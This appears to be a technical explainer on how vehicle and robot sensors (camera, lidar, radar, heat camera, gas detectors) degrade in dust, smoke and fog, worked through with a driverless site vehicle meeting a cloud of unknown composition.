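# Machine perception and sensor fusion in dust, smoke, fog and clouds of unknown composition

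## How machines perceive, and what degrades their perception

Machine perception is the process by which a vehicle, robot or other machine turns sensor readings into an estimate of its surroundings. Most machines that move among people carry several kinds of sensor, and sensor fusion combines their readings into one estimate. Fusion works well in clean air because the sensors make up for each other's weaknesses. It works less well in dust, smoke, fog, spray or vapour because a single cloud can degrade several sensors at once. Anything in the air that weakens or scatters a sensor's signal is called an obscurant. Mine trucks, farm machines, fire-service robots and ordinary cars all encounter obscurants, and sometimes nobody present knows what the cloud is made of.

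### From sensor to action

*Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) starts from the observation that robots have no direct access to the world and must infer it from partial, noisy measurements. The inference runs through six steps. First, a sensor takes a measurement, as when a radar antenna picks up returning radio waves. Detection then finds signs that something is there, such as an echo that stands out from the background. Tracking links detections over time into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and identity. Classification labels the object, for example as a person, truck or pallet. Fusion combines data from different sensors, and planning chooses a path and a speed. The order varies. Some systems fuse raw readings before they detect anything, while others keep separate tracks for each sensor and merge them at the end.

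*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of methods for forecasting where other road users will go, describes how errors in detection and tracking carry over into the forecast. Even a good planner cannot respond to an echo that the detection step has discarded as noise. Unstable classification also does harm. Before the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an experimental Uber car had detected the woman in its path but kept changing how it classified her.

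Three of the five sensors that matter most here are cameras, lidar and radar. A camera records visible light and gives the richest detail for recognising objects, but it can only estimate distance from geometry, and glare, bad weather and sudden changes of light all degrade it (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light, which gives an accurate three-dimensional picture, but fog, rain and surfaces that absorb the laser reduce its returns. Radar uses radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 GHz on vehicles, and measures speed as well as range. Darkness and weather affect it little, but *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) reports that its low resolution limits how finely it can classify objects. Radar waves that bounce off nearby structures can also produce ghost objects.

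A heat camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off, so a warm body or engine shows up without a lamp. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) describes a system that pairs a heat camera with radar for work in smoke. A gas detector measures the concentration of particular gases in the air that reaches it. It gives no picture or range, but it helps identify what is in the air, which the other four sensors mostly do not.

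*All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates camera and lidar as poor and radar as very good in heavy rain, fog, snow and dust. These ratings are a fair but coarse first guide. Dirt or a film of water on the radar's cover also weakens its signal, so radar can perform worse in weather that its waves would otherwise pass through easily.

### A site vehicle meets a cloud

In this example, a driverless vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) on an industrial site when a cloud of unknown composition drifts across its route. The near edge of the cloud is 20 m ahead. Visibility inside it is 30 m, meaning that the contrast of a dark object falls to 5 per cent at that distance. For visible light, visibility is about 3 divided by the extinction coefficient, the rate per metre at which a beam loses power by scattering and absorption, so the coefficient here is about 0.1 per metre. Radar picks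 up an echo from 35 m ahead, so its source is 15 m inside the cloud. A remote operator is watching on a screen and can intervene. If the source is stationary and the vehicle holds its speed, the vehicle will enter the cloud after 2 seconds and reach the source after 3.5 seconds.

### Four kinds of bad input

Mohan sorts the problems of robot perception into incomplete evidence (the object is hidden or has not yet appeared), incomplete knowledge (the object is new to the system) and incomplete reliability (sensors degrade or disagree). It helps designers of the fusion step to divide the third category further and consider what arrives from each sensor.

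Missing input is the simplest case. A cable breaks, or the lidar stops sending, and no data come.

Corrupted input still arrives on time and in the right format, but its content is degraded. Inside the cloud, the camera image turns grey, and the few lidar returns from the object are mixed with returns from the dust.

Input that differs from a classifier's training data is usually called out-of-distribution, and it can still be accurate. For example, a heat camera may show a sharp outline of an overturned skip even though nothing in the training data resembles it.

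Two sensor readings can conflict even when both are accurate. For example, lidar may get a strong return from the edge of a cloud at 20 m, where radar detects nothing, while radar gets an echo from 35 m, where lidar detects nothing. The system needs an explanation that fits both readings, such as a cloud that stops most of the light but lets radio waves through. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) observes that research has concentrated on detecting objects in bad weather and has largely left open how contradictory readings affect later decisions.

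These kinds are not sharply distinct. An engineer who wants the lidar to detect only solid surfaces can reasonably classify the return at 20 m as corruption.

Corrupted input is more dangerous than missing input, mainly because software can easily overlook it. When a data stream stops, a simple timer can detect the gap, and the machine can slow down or fall back on its other sensors. A corrupted stream passes the same check. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) describes how camera and lidar can both stay connected, synchronised and correctly aligned while the network turns their degraded readings into features of the expected shape. The fusion step then takes in these features like any others.

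Thai and colleagues tested MoME, a camera-lidar detector designed to allow for sensor failures. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports objects that aren't there.

| Input to MoME | Score |
|---|---|
| Clean data | 71.19 |
| Simulated fog | 68.50 |
| All lidar data missing | 42.40 |
| Simulated lidar crosstalk (stray pulses from other lidars) | 10.82 |

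Bad lidar data lowered this detector's score far more than missing lidar data did. This result may not generalise. The missing-lidar and crosstalk figures come from separate test protocols, and Thai and colleagues do not compare them. In published results, crosstalk had little effect on three other detectors, which all stayed above 67, while two detectors that rely heavily on lidar fell to zero without it. Fog lowered MoME's score by less than three points, but it reduced a different detector's average precision for cars from 85.92 to 45.08 on a different driving dataset.

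Other papers also differ on whether missing or corrupted input is worse. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) treats the complete removal of a sensor as the more extreme test, which is reasonable if the measure is how much information is lost. In experiments with RFID, the radio tags used in shops and warehouses, *Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026) found that partly corrupted input could do more harm than missing input. *UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026) shows that a failed camera can make a lidar-camera system perform worse than lidar alone. It reports that such corruption lowers leading methods' scores for labelling the scene and separating its objects by 5 to 16 percentage points.

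The test scores do not settle the ranking, because it changes with the detector and the type of corruption. The argument from detectability does not depend on either. A vehicle can stop if it detects that it has lost its lidar, but it will drive on as before if the lidar data is corrupted and it has no check for corruption.

### Something broke, or everything worked

Automotive safety engineering distinguishes broken equipment from inadequate equipment, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a separate standard for each. ISO 26262 covers faults. As Possenti and colleagues explain its terms, a fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a component or system to fail, an error is a discrepancy between a value and the correct value, and a failure is the end of an intended behaviour. For example, a cracked lens is a fault, the distorted image is an error, and if the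 vehicle then stops recognising people, that is a failure. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy for automated mobility, distinguishes permanent, intermittent and transient faults, and lists a component about to break down as a typical source of intermittent ones.

The site vehicle's lidar may meet its full specification and still return nothing useful from 15 m inside the cloud. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this kind of performance limit. It concerns hazards from functional insufficiencies, which occur when the specification omits something, such as the vehicle's exposure to dust, or when the equipment performs too weakly for the task. An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, here the cloud, turns it into hazardous behaviour.

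ISO (2022) acknowledges that one could regard such insufficiencies as systematic faults. It treats them separately because ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that a function is safe when it works as intended, and covers only departures from that intended function. A self-test for broken parts can therefore pass in the middle of a dust cloud, since no part is broken, but the result is little evidence that the system is safe there.

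*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes this division because keeping the two frameworks consistent takes extra effort. It also finds no way to validate an ISO 26262 safety concept in the presence of sensor noise using that standard's own methods. Some real cases also fall under both standards. Possenti and colleagues, who have released a toolkit for injecting sensor faults into recorded data, assign hardware, calibration and software problems to ISO 26262 and environmental interference to ISO 21448. They add a category for combinations, such as a worn lidar scanner in fog, which produces irregular, moving blind spots. They call all of these "faults". Reserving the word for ISO 26262 problems seems more useful to a builder, because a broken part needs repair, while a performance limit needs a different sensor, a slower speed or a rule about when to stay away.

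Neither standard fits the site vehicle exactly. ISO 21448 covers series-production road vehicles, so it applies here only by analogy, although it does include remote operators whose actions can affect a vehicle's decisions. It excludes toxicity and fire unless the vehicle's intended function directly causes them, so determining whether the cloud is poisonous requires a separate analysis.

### Noise in the data and gaps in the model

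A system can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. *UECP* (2026), a paper on vehicles that share sensor readings, attributes it to sensor noise, variation in the environment and measurement error. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, which was trained on too few examples, or none, of the current situation.

*JUCAL* (2026) separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain for someone who knew the true probability of every answer *y* given the input *x*, written *p*(*y* | *x*). Suppose that, of all radar echoes on the site identical to the one at 35 m, 60 per cent come from parked machines and 40 per cent from stacked pallets. Someone who knew those shares exactly would still not know which of the two was ahead. A model with only three such echoes to learn from also has epistemic uncertainty, because three are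 too few to establish whether the share of machines is 60 per cent or 20.

More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. *JUCAL* notes that a new kind of measurement can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, although textbooks sometimes call it irreducible because more training data does not help. This matters for sensor fusion because a heat camera might separate a warm engine from cold pallets when no number of further radar echoes would. A dust cloud usually raises both uncertainties, because it weakens the signal and produces images unlike those the model trained on. Training on more dusty images may help the model interpret a faint outline, but it will not restore light that the dust has absorbed.

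### Misses, false alarms and stated confidence

A missed detection occurs when a system fails to detect an object that is present, and a false alarm when it detects one that isn't there. If the vehicle brakes for a false alarm, it makes a false stop, which causes delay and may lead to a rear-end collision. Detectors usually score each candidate and apply a threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, so choosing it requires weighing the consequences of each as well as the statistics. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) reports this trade-off in a simulator with 49 object categories. Flagging more objects as possibly unknown caused more false alarms among known objects, while flagging fewer risked missing ambiguous ones. On the test data, recall, the share of objects correctly identified, was 0.89 for known objects and 0.61 for unknown ones.

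A system's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that nine in ten detections with a stated confidence of 0.9 are correct. (Calibrating a sensor means something different, which is establishing exactly where it sits and points.) Mohan warns that under degraded conditions models often produce wrong answers with high confidence. *UECP* describes a related problem in vehicles that pool their data, where a model's confidence often fails to reflect how reliable the underlying sensor evidence is.

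A system can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated in dust. Suppose it produces 1,000 detections at confidence 0.9, of which 950 come from clear air and 50 from dust. If 877 of the clear-air detections and 23 of the dust detections are correct, the total is 900 and the calibration looks perfect. But only 46% of the detections in dust are correct, not 90%. Anyone who buys or approves such a system should ask for calibration figures for each condition.

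The site vehicle's situation raises three questions. What can each sensor still detect through 15 m of cloud? What is the thing at 35 m, and how should the vehicle treat it if no sensor can identify it? What should the screen show the remote operator, who has at most 3.5 seconds and will act differently on "pallet" than on "unknown"?

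## Work out what each sensor can see through dust, smoke and fog

The site vehicle's radar has picked up an echo from 35 m away, and the last 15 m of that distance are inside the cloud. Whether the other sensors can detect the source of the echo depends on how much the cloud weakens the radiation each one uses and whether that radiation passes through the cloud once or twice.

### One crossing or two

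A slice of cloud of small thickness d*r* removes a fixed fraction *a* d*r* of the power that reaches it, where *a* is the extinction coefficient. In a uniform cloud, the fraction of the original power left after a distance *R* is therefore exp(−*aR*). This is the Beer-Lambert law, and *aR* is the optical depth. In a cloud of uneven density, the optical depth is the integral of *a* along the path, so a short dense puff can block as much light as a long thin haze.

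In daylight, the light that a camera records from an object crosses the cloud only once. At *a* = 0.1 per metre, 15 m of cloud lets through exp(−1.5), or 22 per cent, of that light. The cloud also scatters daylight into the lens, which makes the object look grey as well as dim. Lidar sends out its own light, which must cross the cloud twice, so the surviving share is exp(−2*aR*), here exp(−3) or 5 per cent. Radar waves also cross twice, as does the light for a camera at night if the vehicle's lamps illuminate the scene.

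### Particle size and wavelength

The coefficient *a* differs between sensors, even in the same cloud. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021), a method for adding simulated weather to lidar data, calculates *a* by multiplying the number of particles per cubic metre at each diameter *D* by the area of beam that each particle effectively removes, then adding up the results. That area depends on the size parameter, *x* = π*D*/λ, where λ is the wavelength.

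When *x* is much larger than 1, the exact wavelength hardly matters. A particle removes about twice the light that falls on its cross-section, because it intercepts that light and diffracts an equal amount out of the beam. When *x* is much smaller than 1, the radiation passes almost undisturbed. As the wavelength increases, scattering falls with its fourth power and absorption roughly with its first.

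The table gives the expected loss, with *x* in brackets, for one illustrative diameter of each obscurant in a cloud thick enough to spoil the camera's view.

| Sensor and wavelength | Fog, 10 µm | Dust, 20 µm | Smoke, 0.3 µm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, 0.55 µm | heavy (57) | heavy (114) | heavy (1.7) |
| Lidar, 0.905 µm | heavy (35) | heavy (69) | about half the camera's (1.0) |
| Heat camera, 10 µm | somewhat reduced (3) | heavy (6) | slight (0.09) |
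| Radar, 3.9 mm | very slight (0.008) | very slight (0.02) | negligible (0.0002) |

A heat camera therefore has a large advantage in fine smoke, a modest one in fog and perhaps none in coarse dust. These entries are only a starting point, because real clouds mix particle sizes and some minerals absorb strongly near 10 µm. Radar's advantage depends much less on particle size and composition. Fog of 10 µm droplets cuts visibility to 30 m when it holds about a third of a gram of water per cubic metre. On a round trip that crosses 30 m of this fog in total, the water absorbs about 1 per cent of a radar wave's power, while the lidar loses 95 per cent.

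### How far the lidar reaches into the cloud

The power that a lidar receives from a target filling its beam is proportional to the target's reflectivity times exp(−2*aR*)/*R*². Suppose that in clear air a dark target at 100 m gives the weakest echo that the lidar can detect. *LISA* estimates the minimum detectable power in a similar way, from the sensor's maximum range. Inside the cloud, the same target reaches that minimum where exp(−2*aR*)/*R*² = 1/100², which simplifies to

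*R* exp(*aR*) = 100.

For *a* = 0.1 per metre, the solution is about 17.5 m, since exp(1.75) is 5.75 and 17.5 × 5.75 is close to 100. The cloud cuts the lidar's range by more than four fifths.

The site vehicle has not yet entered the cloud, so the first 20 m of the lidar beam's path is clear. If the beam can penetrate *d* metres of cloud, the condition becomes (20 + *d*) exp(*ad*) = 100, which gives *d* = 11.5 m and a total range of 31.5 m. A dark object at 35 m returns only 41 per cent of the power needed for detection. If the vehicle holds its speed, the lidar first detects the object 1.3 seconds later, from 22 m away.

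The calculation assumes that the cloud weakens the laser as much as visible light, because visibility gives *a* only for visible light. This is reasonable in fog, where the droplets are large compared with both wavelengths. Fine smoke, however, may weaken the laser half as much as visible light. Water droplets of a uniform 2 µm can weaken near-infrared light roughly twice as much as green light, although a mixture of sizes mostly evens this out. If the composition is unknown, a sensible precaution is to repeat the calculation with half and double the visible coefficient.

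| *a* for the laser, per metre | Dark-target range inside the cloud | Range from the vehicle, 20 m outside | Dark object at 35 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26.5 m | 38.9 m | detected |
| 0.1 | 17.5 m | 31.5 m | missed |
| 0.2 | 11.0 m | 26.6 m | missed |

For a vehicle at this distance, the composition of the cloud alone can determine whether the lidar detects the object, so the lack of a lidar return from 35 m is not evidence that the space is empty. Until the range estimate narrows, the planner should use the lowest range to set a safe speed. At that range, the lidar would first detect the object from 11 m, leaving 1.1 seconds before impact at 10 m/s.

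### What happened in fog and dust tests

In *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020) tested a Velodyne UltraPuck, a common 903 nm lidar, in a 30 m fog chamber in France. They filled the chamber with fog until visibility was about 10 m, then recorded the lidar's output as the fog thinned. The targets stood 5 to 27 m away and included boards reflecting 5, 50 and 90 per cent of the light, a dummy, a car and two traffic signs. For each laser direction, they looked for the "disappear visibility", the lowest visibility at which the lidar gives the target's true distance.

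For one point on the darkest board, 15 m away, that visibility was 77 m. In thicker fog the lidar reported false distances much shorter than 15 m, which rose towards the true value as the air cleared. Both traffic signs, which reflect light straight back to its source, were fully visible at the same distance when visibility was only 15 m. Parts of one object also appeared at different times. The car's number plate appeared first and its tyres and windows late, and the dummy's dark lower half appeared after its upper half. The lidar might likewise detect a reflective vest before the legs of the person wearing it.

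The range equation overestimates this lidar's performance. The manufacturer states a range of 200 m for a surface reflecting 80 per cent. If that is the limit of detection, a 5 per cent surface should be detectable at 50 m in clear air, and at 15 m once visibility reaches about 37 m. In the measurements, detection at 15 m required twice that visibility. Part of the difference probably arises because the lidar was set to report only the strongest echo, and fog close to the lens returns a strong one. Li and colleagues also point out that a wet surface reflects less than a dry one. Extrapolating is difficult too, because their statistical model, trained on these data, became less accurate with distance. For surfaces with a measured reflectivity below 10, its average error in visibility grew from about 6 m at distances of 10 to 15 m to almost 32 m at distances of 25 to 30 m.

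Dust is harder to reproduce than fog. For *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (2021), Hadj-Bachir, de Souza and colleagues released flour, cement and calcium carbonate in a garage with a car 16 m from two lidars and a truck at 40 m. In their published results, a thin cloud 6 m away added some false points but left both vehicles detectable, while a dense cloud at the same distance hid them completely. All the powders reflected laser light, most strongly from the side facing the sensor, and less as the cloud moved further away. Video cameras recorded the cloud's size and movement, but the results compare only "low" and "strong" density, so they don't give a limit that a builder could use.

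Phillips, Guenther and McAree (2017), in *When the Dust Settles*, compared lidar's behaviour in dust with measured transmittance, the share of light that gets through. They found the behaviour systematic and sorted it into four types by the shape of the returning pulse. A lidar that detects dust measures the distance to the cloud's leading edge, so the dust looks like a surface rather than random noise and is easily mistaken for an obstacle. Dust began to affect the measurements when transmittance fell below about 71 to 74 per cent, though this varied with conditions. In the site vehicle's cloud, transmittance falls to that level after about 3 m. The lidar could still measure the distance to a poorly reflecting target at 6 per cent transmittance, and to a retroreflector at 2 per cent.

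*A probabilistic model for simulating the effect of airborne dust* (Goodin, Durst and colleagues, 2013) supports the idea that lidar behaves predictably in dust. For two types of ground-based lidar, the probability of a return from dust closely followed the dust's optical depth (R² above 0.95). A simulation can use that relation to determine which laser pulses the dust intercepts.

Ryde and Hillier (2009), in *Performance of laser and radar ranging devices in adverse environmental conditions*, give a stricter limit. They tested laser scanners and a radar intended for mine machinery in dust and rain they generated, and concluded that the lasers are suitable for targets closer than 25 m when more than 92 to 93 per cent of the light gets through each metre. In the example's cloud, 90.5 per cent gets through each metre, which is below that limit.

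The next table converts these limits to visibility so they can be compared, using 3/*a* and a target behind 15 m of uniform cloud. The conversion assumes that the transmittance reported by Phillips and colleagues is one-way. If it covers the round trip, the visibilities calculated from it double.

| Test | Target | Visibility needed |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, fog | one point on a 5 per cent board | 77 m |
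| Li and colleagues, fog | traffic signs | 15 m or less |
| Ryde and Hillier, dust and rain | targets within 25 m | 36 to 41 m |
| Phillips and colleagues, dust | low reflectivity | 16 m |
| Phillips and colleagues, dust | retroreflector | 12 m |

The figures for dark targets differ almost fivefold, and the tests used different lidars, particles, criteria for success and cloud positions. In the fog chamber the obscurant began at the lens, where its echo is strongest, whereas Phillips and colleagues report that dust matters less in the far field. Dust will therefore interfere more with the site vehicle's lidar once the vehicle drives into the cloud. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, which tracks fixed targets outdoors, warns that trends for one target may not hold for targets of a different material, shape or distance. For a safety decision I would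 use the fog-chamber figure for dark targets, unless the builder has test results for the actual lidar in the actual dust.

Lidar can still work in clouds too thick for a camera. Researchers from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, told Mining Technology, a trade publication, that their lasers detected targets accurately after the targets had vanished from video. Lidar can do this even though its light crosses the cloud twice and daylight crosses only once, because it can separate the cloud's echo from the target's by arrival time. A camera adds all the light together.

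### First, strongest and last returns

One laser pulse can produce several echoes, such as one from the edge of a cloud and another from a machine inside it. Many lidars let the user choose which to report. First-return mode reports the nearest valid echo, last-return mode the farthest, and strongest-return mode the one with the most power.

In the site vehicle's cloud, the choice of return mode can determine whether the lidar reports an object. These figures are for a cloud of water droplets, a 5-nanosecond laser pulse and a dark object that reflects 10 per cent of the light. Per unit of solid angle, droplets send back roughly a twentieth of the light they remove from the beam. The cloud's edge at 20 m gives an echo nearly three times the detection limit and about seven times as strong as the dark object's at 35 m. The object's echo is too weak to register, so the lidar reports only the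 cloud in every mode. An object at the same distance that reflects 50 per cent gives an echo about twice the detection limit, but still weaker than the cloud's. The lidar would report this object in last-return mode, but in strongest-return mode it would discard the object and report the cloud.

*Autoware in Construction* (Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect on a large dump truck that the team is converting to driverless operation with Autoware, an open-source driving system. In strongest-return mode, nearby dust dominated the lidar picture. Last-return mode preserved more of the ground and the objects behind the dust, so the team prefers it.

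There is also a case for using first returns. *Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives* used them in tests of water drops on a lidar cover, because avoiding the closest object is likely to matter more to a moving vehicle than finding the strongest reflection. If a pulse clips a wire fence and then hits a wall, a lidar in last-return mode reports only the wall. Windows and foliage, two of the cases in *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns* (2026), can also produce several echoes along one line. If the lidar can output more than one return, it is safer to keep them all and compare them later in software.

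*Guided Direct Time-of-Flight Lidar Using Stereo Cameras for Enhanced Laser Power Efficiency* describes a system that uses a pair of cameras to estimate the distance to each point, so that the lidar looks for an echo only around the matching arrival time. This excludes early echoes from fog, but the cameras must still be able to make out the object. In an outdoor test, the system measured the distance to a car as far as 60 m away.

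### Dust filters, and what else they remove

Dust usually gives weak echoes, so software can delete weak points before they trigger a false stop. On the construction truck, Otsuki and colleagues ran such a filter in four steps:

1. The software flags every point whose intensity falls below a threshold set for that lidar.
2. It merges the points from all the lidars, keeping the flags.
3. It separates ground from other surfaces, with the flagged points still present because removing them earlier would make the ground estimate unstable.
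4. It deletes flagged points that are not ground and passes the rest to the object detector.

Each lidar needs its own intensity threshold because a reading of 5 on one is not equivalent to 5 on another. Otsuki and colleagues found that intensity ranges differ between manufacturers, between models from the same manufacturer, and between spinning and solid-state designs. A single threshold for the merged points could keep dust points from one sensor and delete obstacle points from another.

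In the test, points with an intensity of 1 or lower closely matched the dust, while traffic cones and a mannequin behind it stayed well above that threshold. However, most points from ground that the dust partly hid were also at or below 1. The filter can therefore delete points from a real surface if enough dust is in front of it. The evidence is a set of pictures from one scene, with no count of the obstacles the filter deleted.

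This is easy to calculate on an intensity scale that corrects for distance but not for the cloud. Only 5 per cent of the laser light survives the round trip through 15 m of the example's cloud, so a surface reflecting 50 per cent would appear to reflect 2.5 per cent, and one reflecting 10 per cent would appear to reflect 0.5 per cent. The echo from a dark tyre or a person in dark clothes could be just strong enough to detect, but the filter would then discard it.

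Some filters add a second test to protect such objects. Afzalaghaeinaeini, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *Design of Dust-Filtering Algorithms for LiDAR Sensors Using Intensity and Range Information*, raised dust with a leaf blower 4 to 10 m from a Velodyne VLP-16. The dust points had intensities between 0 and 10 on the sensor's scale of 0 to 255, and in one scene 71 per cent of them had the value 1. About 88 per cent of non-dust points were above 8. The filter deletes a point only if its intensity is below a threshold and it has few close neighbours. The first version searched for neighbours within a fixed radius and failed beyond about 15 m, because lidar points spread out with distance and even those on a solid surface had too few neighbours. A second version, LIDROR, widens the search radius in proportion to distance and kept more of these surfaces.

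Afzalaghaeinaeini and colleagues report an F1 score of 97.55 per cent for LIDROR, against 49.46 for the best older filter. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of selected points that were correct. The comparison seems flawed, because their published accuracy figures fit the other scores only if they counted dust as the target for the older filters and real surfaces as the target for LIDROR. Recalculated with dust as the target, LIDROR's F1 would be about 68 per cent, still higher than the best older filter's score. LIDROR removed about 91 per cent of the dust, but around 45 per cent of the points it deleted belonged to real surfaces.

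LIDROR also took 0.41 seconds per scan in MATLAB on a laptop processor, and the site vehicle would travel 4 m in that time. Faster code would shorten the delay, but the filter could still delete an obstacle. I would therefore let a dust filter lower a point's weight but not delete the point, at least where radar has an echo from the same place.

### Radar and heat cameras, and where they fail

Ryde and Hillier found radar almost unaffected by dust that cut visibility to 10 m and by rain of 50 to 70 mm per hour. Its range measurements were accurate to 0.1 m with a corner reflector, a metal target that returns radar strongly, but only to 0.3 m on a haul truck. They judged the radar inadequate for locating unmodified haul trucks because of this accuracy, false echoes in empty space and slow scanning. CSIRO researchers interviewed by Mining Technology also attributed the radar's poor accuracy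 in range and angle to its wide beam. A beam 2 degrees wide covers 1.2 m at 35 m, so it can merge a person with the machine beside them. Newer radars scan faster and resolve more detail than those of 2009, but the trade-off between antenna size and angular detail remains.

For the site vehicle, the radar's distance measurement of 35 m is more reliable than any outline produced from its data. A weak echo doesn't necessarily mean a small object either. Dry wood and plastic reflect radar poorly compared with metal, so a stack of pallets may return a weaker echo than a steel post.

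Smoke has received less testing than fog or dust. *Rangefinding in Fire Smoke Environments*, a Virginia Tech thesis, compared eleven sensors in small-scale tests with dense, cool smoke and thin, hot smoke. Radar and long-wave infrared cameras, the usual kind of thermal camera, outperformed the others in both. The thesis also describes using two of these cameras together to estimate distance, which one alone normally can't do, from the differences between their images.

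A heat camera relies on differences in temperature, so a pallet at the same temperature as the ground behind it may be nearly invisible even in clean air. In a fire, hot gas and soot also emit infrared radiation and can wash out the picture. Wagner, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fire Through Thermal Radiation Fields for Mobile Robots*, note that heat cameras measure the temperature of visible surfaces, not of the air in between. A robot could therefore see a doorway clearly and still drive into dangerous heat. For their walking robot, they estimated the heat in the empty space from the size of the fire and an assumed flame temperature of 1,200°C. They also had to change the usual method of aligning the heat camera with the other cameras because it had a low resolution and a narrow view.

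Good results in stage smoke do not show that a sensor will work in a fire. Ladstädter (2023), in *Multi-Sensor Visibility Study based on a Hot Smoke Experiment in a Tunnel*, points out that many robotics tests use cold smoke, which differs from fire smoke in its material and how it spreads. Moist fog and dry, hot smoke also have very different properties for an infrared laser scanner. A test report should therefore name the obscurant and give its temperature and measured density.

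### Dirt on the sensor window

Dust and mud also collect on the sensors, and the CSIRO researchers warned that a film of either can blind a laser. If a thin, even film lets through 70 per cent of the light, 49 per cent remains after the laser crosses it both ways. Because the echo weakens with the square of distance, the range in clear air falls from 100 m to 70 m. In the example's cloud, the same film reduces the range from 17.5 m to only about 15 m. A dirty window therefore shortens the range most in clean air, after the cloud has passed and the vehicle has returned to its normal speed.

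A patch of mud can completely block one part of a lidar's view while the rest works normally, so an average over the whole scan may look normal. Water drops act as small lenses and bend the beam. A speck on a camera is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a soft blur that resembles haze in the scene.

Radar covers get dirty too. Visage Technologies' *Why Dust Is One of the Most Complex Problems in Off-Highway Autonomy* cites research in which dirt with a higher water content weakened the signal more and reduced detection. This is weak evidence because the article is a company blog post and Visage sells perception software, but liquid water strongly absorbs millimetre waves, which supports the finding. Washing the cover helps only if the washer leaves no film of water.

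## Identify the cloud, or treat it as hazardous

A cloud's composition affects the lidar's range, whether a person can breathe in the cloud, and whether a spark from the vehicle could ignite it. Optical sensors give only hints about composition. A cloud that dims the visible-light camera's image much more than the thermal camera's probably consists of fine particles, but smoke from burning wood and smoke from burning plastic can look the same on both. Identifying the chemicals requires a gas detector or an infrared spectrometer.

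While the site vehicle is 20 m from the cloud, its gas detectors sample clean air, so a low reading is no evidence about the cloud. Many toxic-gas cells are also slow, taking about half a minute to reach 90 per cent of their final reading. At 10 m/s, the vehicle covers 300 m in that time.

### Catalytic beads and electrochemical cells

A catalytic bead detector finds flammable gas by burning a little of it. Current heats a wire coil inside a bead that carries a catalyst. The gas burns on the bead's surface, and the extra heat raises the wire's resistance. A second bead, which has no active catalyst, corrects for the temperature and humidity of the air. The instrument converts the difference in resistance between the two beads into a percentage of the lower explosive limit, the lowest concentration of gas in air at which a flame can spread.

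A catalytic bead sensor detects flammable gas by burning it, so it reads low where oxygen is scarce. It can also read low when there is too much gas for the available oxygen, and the display may climb to full scale and then fall back to a figure that looks safe. Silicone vapour from sealants and lubricants can poison the catalyst, after which the sensor may read zero even in explosive air. Detecting this fault requires exposing the sensor to test gas, because an electrical self-test does not reveal it.

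Even a correct reading covers only the risk of fire. NIOSH's *Benzene*, a data sheet from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, gives a lower explosive limit of 1.2 per cent, or 12,000 parts per million (ppm). An alarm set at a tenth of that limit sounds at 1,200 ppm, but benzene is immediately dangerous to life or health at 500 ppm. For acrolein, an irritant in many kinds of smoke, NIOSH's *Acrolein* gives a lower explosive limit of 2.8 per cent and an immediately dangerous concentration of 2 ppm, so the same alarm would sound at 1,400 times the dangerous concentration.

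An electrochemical cell is designed to detect one toxic gas, such as carbon monoxide. The gas passes through a membrane and reacts at an electrode, producing a current proportional to the gas's concentration. Other gases can react there too. Hydrogen raises the reading of many carbon monoxide cells, and in some cells an interfering gas reverses the current, so two toxic gases together can read close to zero. Honeywell's *Protocol for Testing Toxic Gas* (2012), a detector maker's guide, covers tests for interfering substances, drift and recovery time under conditions that simulate real use. On an industrial site, those conditions would include diesel exhaust and a dusty inlet.

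### One number for many vapours

A photoionisation detector (PID) can show zero in a lethal cloud. It shines ultraviolet light on the air sample and measures the current from the molecules that lose electrons. In general it responds to any vapour whose ionisation energy is below the energy of the lamp's photons, commonly 10.6 electronvolts (eV). Carbon monoxide needs 14.01 eV, according to RAE Systems' *PID Training Outline*, so no PID lamp can ionise it. RAE Systems' *Correction Factors and Ionization Energies* (2018), a table for the company's own detectors, also lists no response at 10.6 eV to methane, hydrogen cyanide or phosgene.

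Users normally calibrate a PID with isobutylene, then multiply the reading by a correction factor for the vapour they believe is present. Suppose the cloud reaches the site vehicle and the PID reads 10 ppm. The table converts that reading for three candidate vapours, using RAE Systems' published exposure limits and its correction factors for a 10.6 eV lamp.

| Candidate | Correction factor | Actual concentration | Exposure limit | Concentration divided by limit |
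|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetone | 0.9 | 9 ppm | 500 ppm | 0.018 |
| Benzene | 0.47 | 4.7 ppm | 0.5 ppm | 9.4 |
| Acrolein | 3.9 | 39 ppm | 0.1 ppm | 390 |

The reading alone does not establish that the air is safe. If the vapour is acetone, the concentration is less than a fiftieth of the limit for a working day. If it is acrolein, the concentration is almost 20 times the level that NIOSH considers immediately dangerous. These limits come from a 2005 guide, and a builder should check current ones, but no revision would eliminate a difference this large.

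One cautious response is to set the alarm for the worst candidate. Dividing each gas's limit by its factor gives the reading at that limit: 556 ppm for acetone, 1.1 ppm for benzene and 0.026 ppm for acrolein. Many PIDs display steps of 0.1 ppm, so they could not show the acrolein figure, and a more sensitive one would probably sound the alarm whenever a diesel engine passed.

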